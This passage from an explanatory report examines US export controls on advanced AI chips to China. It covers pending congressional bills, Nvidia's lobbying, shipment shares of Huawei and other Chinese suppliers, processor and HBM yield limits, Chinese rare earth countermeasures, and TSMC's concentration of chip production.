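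The bill would also have been awkward to apply. An American company could have claimed chips it didn't urgently need just to keep them from a competitor. A right to buy H200s wouldn't have helped a company that was waiting for B300s. The January rule handles this better because it protects orders for any of the seller's advanced chips.

Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with the White House's support, that got the GAIN AI Act removed from the annual defense bill in late 2025, according to Eastland's Bloomberg report *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Huang had called the act "detrimental" to the United States. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, he said the highest-end chips should go to American companies. Banks asked why Nvidia had fought an act that would have done that, and Huang said he didn't know its details.

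#### From first call to refusal

Banks has since shifted from proposing a priority rule to proposing a ban. His current bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and would restrict remote access. According to Eastland, it would not ban H200s, so the trade-off in the example would remain.

Two related bills address other routes. The Chip Security Act, the location-tracking bill, would also accept inventory monitoring. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China, first by negotiating with allies and then, if necessary, by applying US controls to foreign companies. Lawmakers softened it so that companies such as ASML could still service restricted machines in China with US permission.

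The Senate put all three in its version of the defense bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the administration had commented on them without endorsing them. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include them in the final text. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

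Nvidia and AMD had asked the administration in September to press Congress over the provisions, according to a Politico story relayed by Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. They argued that parts of the bills would be hard to carry out and that broad restrictions would push China to develop its own chips faster. Nvidia has since made some concession on tracking, saying on November 30 that it would require AI cloud companies outside the United States to install its location software, which had been optional.

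### How much Chinese suppliers can make

A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia can rent chips abroad, buy smuggled ones or turn to a domestic supplier. Renting abroad became more limited in November 2026 and buying smuggled chips is illegal under US law, so more demand should go to domestic suppliers, mainly Huawei.

The market research firm IDC has the best recent count of data center AI chips shipped in China, covering the first half of 2026. Baptista and Pan described IDC's report for Reuters in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*.

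| Supplier | Share of shipments |
| --- | --- |
| Nvidia | 34% (678,000 chips) |
| Huawei | 28% (572,000 chips) |
| T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit | 7% |
| Cambricon | 5% |
| Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip unit | 4% |
| Hygon | 3% |
| All others | About 19% |

Nvidia's shipments fell 44% from a year earlier, while Huawei's rose from a little over 300,000. The five Chinese suppliers in the table together have 47%, and IDC tracks six more, so the Chinese share is plausibly above half. Li (July 2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, also put the Chinese share above half and added that Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models.

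IDC didn't say which models make up Nvidia's 678,000 chips. Few can be licensed H200s, because Nvidia had sold perhaps 33,000 of those by late July. The rest may be older H20s, weaker models or smuggled chips. If IDC counted smuggled chips, Nvidia's lawful share is much lower than 34%, and if it didn't, Chinese companies rely on Nvidia more than the table shows.

Shares of shipments also overstate Huawei's computing power. If all 572,000 of its chips had been Ascend 910Cs, with a TPP of about 12,000 each, they would have equaled about 430,000 H200s, or 120,000 B300s. That is near the top of the range Feith gave the Senate for Huawei's whole year. Either many of Huawei's shipments were weaker chips or his estimate was too low.

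Huawei's shipments can also exceed its production. In June 2025, BIS's Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. IDC counts more than that shipped in the first six months alone. The two may define AI chips differently, which would explain part of the gap, but Huawei could also draw on the 2 million or more dies that TSMC had unknowingly made for it. Some of the "domestic" supply in 2025, and perhaps in 2026, therefore used dies made in Taiwan.

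Huawei's output is small compared with Nvidia's worldwide output, and the gap may be widening. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), a paper on chip performance, cites an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and will be 2.2% in 2027. Huawei can nearly double its shipments and still fall further behind, because Nvidia's suppliers are growing faster.

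#### Processor yields

SMIC makes Huawei's newer processors without EUV machines, so it has to print the finest layers in several passes. Each pass adds cost and can introduce defects. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40% of Huawei's AI processors were usable, up from about 20% a year earlier.

If a wafer holds 80 dies, a 20% yield gives 16 good ones, enough for eight 910Cs, which use two dies each. At a 40% yield, the same wafer gives enough for sixteen 910Cs. Huawei doubled its output per wafer over that year without SMIC adding any machines, and further yield improvements would raise it again. But yields can't go above 100%, so later growth will depend more on how many wafers SMIC can process.

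#### Memory

HBM is now probably the tighter limit for China, because the stockpile from before the December 2024 control has probably run out.

CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory, plans to start limited production of HBM3E, the type used in the H200 and Blackwell chips. Only 20% to 30% of what it makes is usable, against about 70% at SK Hynix, according to an October 2026 Reuters report carried by The Standard, *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. CXMT would therefore get roughly a third as many good stacks from the same number of wafers. One of Reuters's sources said that in tests the memory performed more like HBM3, the previous generation.

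A company normally wouldn't start production at such yields. CXMT is doing so because Chinese chip designers can't get enough memory any other way. Some buy foreign HBM through unofficial channels at several times the usual price.

Huawei says it designed its own HBM and already uses it in the Ascend 950 series, but it hasn't named the manufacturer. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) concludes that no Chinese company can yet produce HBM in volume, and Huawei has no memory factory of its own. The HBM could come from an undisclosed Chinese line, foreign parts or both.

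The shortage has raised prices. Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese designers raised theirs by 20% to 50% in two months, according to a Reuters report cited in CNews's *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ за два месяца* (2026). Huawei's list price for the Ascend 950DT rose to more than 250,000 yuan, about $37,000, while Nvidia had planned to charge Chinese buyers about $27,000 for an H200. The 950DT has 144 gigabytes of memory that transfers 4,000 gigabytes a second, slightly slower than the H200's. Customers still buy the Huawei chip because legal H200s are scarce and smuggled ones cost far more.

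The rapid price increases suggest that the controls have sent Chinese suppliers more orders than they can fill. Prices would rise more slowly if Chinese factories could make more chips to replace the blocked ones.

### Whether the controls caused the shift

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has repeatedly argued that US controls handed Huawei a $50 billion market. The timing partly supports him. He says Nvidia had around 95% of China's market for advanced AI chips before the controls, and IDC put its share at 34% in early 2026.

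But Beijing wanted this result long before 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, aimed to replace much of the country's imported technology. Huawei launched its first Ascend data center processor in 2019. Chinese officials kept pushing to replace imported chips when Washington loosened its rules on the H20 in 2025 and the H200 in 2026.

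Chinese companies' orders are the best evidence that Chinese policy alone would not have moved them to domestic chips. After years of official encouragement to buy domestic chips, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent still tried to buy Nvidia's whenever they could. Without the controls, they would probably have kept buying Nvidia chips for several more years, and Huawei would have had fewer customers to help it improve its software.

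The two explanations also aren't independent. Washington's reversal on the H20 in 2025 would have given Chinese officials a stronger reason to distrust American supply, whatever their government had planned before. So the controls probably both pushed companies toward Huawei and hardened Beijing's policy. Nobody has a good way to tell how much of the 34% each cause explains.

Which controls are involved may matter more for judging them. Blocking finished chips raises demand for Huawei's, while blocking lithography machines and HBM limits how many Huawei can supply. Nvidia and AMD are describing the first effect when they warn that restrictions speed up Chinese chipmaking. The high prices and poor memory yields of 2026 are signs of the second. The companies' warning would be much stronger if China could buy the tools freely but not the chips. The Match Act aims to close gaps in the tool controls,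 and if it succeeds, it will weaken the companies' main argument.

### China's hold on materials

Part of the supply chain is also concentrated in China, which refines about 90% of the world's rare earths and produces almost all newly refined gallium. Rare earths go into strong magnets, lasers and polishing powders, and gallium goes into some specialized chips. Lithography machines and other factory tools contain rare earth magnets, so a long cutoff of Chinese supplies could eventually slow the factories that make Nvidia's chips.

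China has used this position to respond to US rules. On December 3, 2024, the day after BIS released its HBM controls, China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States. In October 2025, after BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries, China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Requests involving the most advanced chips would get case-by-case review. The measure copied the logic of the US foreign direct product rule and would have applied to factories in Taiwan and the Netherlands.

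China suspended the October measures for a year, until November 10, 2026, in the truce under which BIS suspended its own rule. China also suspended the gallium ban. It therefore won a concession by threatening its main measure, before that measure had taken effect.

Chinese export controls on rare earths would be hard to enforce for long. Chip factories need only small quantities, which traders can ship through a third country or buyers can store for years. Unlike AI chips, stockpiled rare earths don't quickly become outdated. Mines and refineries outside China are also technically simpler to build than advanced chip factories, although they take years and often lose money when China lowers its prices. China has the most leverage in the first year or two of a dispute, before other suppliers can respond. That may be long enough to influence US chip policy, which has changed several times a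 year.

### How long concentrated supply stays useful

The shortage will probably ease before chip production spreads to more companies. TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way. Its 2027 packaging target is more than double its 2026 capacity, and a second Arizona factory should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027. But TSMC is doing most of the building, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging at about 90%. In its talks about Terafab, a factory project backed by Elon Musk, TSMC insists on running any plant it joins. BIS would therefore still be regulating the same few companies.

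As long as every chip has another buyer, Nvidia loses little from a ban on sales to China. Once supply catches up with demand, perhaps around 2028 if the new factories open on time, each refused order would mean lost revenue for Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers. These companies would probably oppose the controls more strongly, and Taiwan and South Korea would probably face more pressure to oppose them too.

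China's own production matters more for how long the controls can limit its computing power. A complete Chinese supply chain would include no company that needs American permission.

Huawei's published plans suggest it is closing the gap in memory speed. The Ascend 960, due in the first quarter of 2027, should have 288 gigabytes of Huawei's own HBM running at 9,600 gigabytes a second, compared with 8,000 for Nvidia's B300, according to *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026). The design bonds whole wafers together instead of connecting the layers through vertical holes in the silicon, which demands very precise alignment and may lower yields. If Huawei can make only small numbers of the chip, it wouldn't replace Nvidia's chips.

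On current evidence, Chinese factories are unlikely to meet most of the country's demand for advanced AI chips before 2028. A breakthrough in HBM yields could let them do so sooner by supplying the memory that SMIC's processors lack. Outsiders may not notice such a breakthrough quickly, because they still don't know who makes Huawei's HBM.
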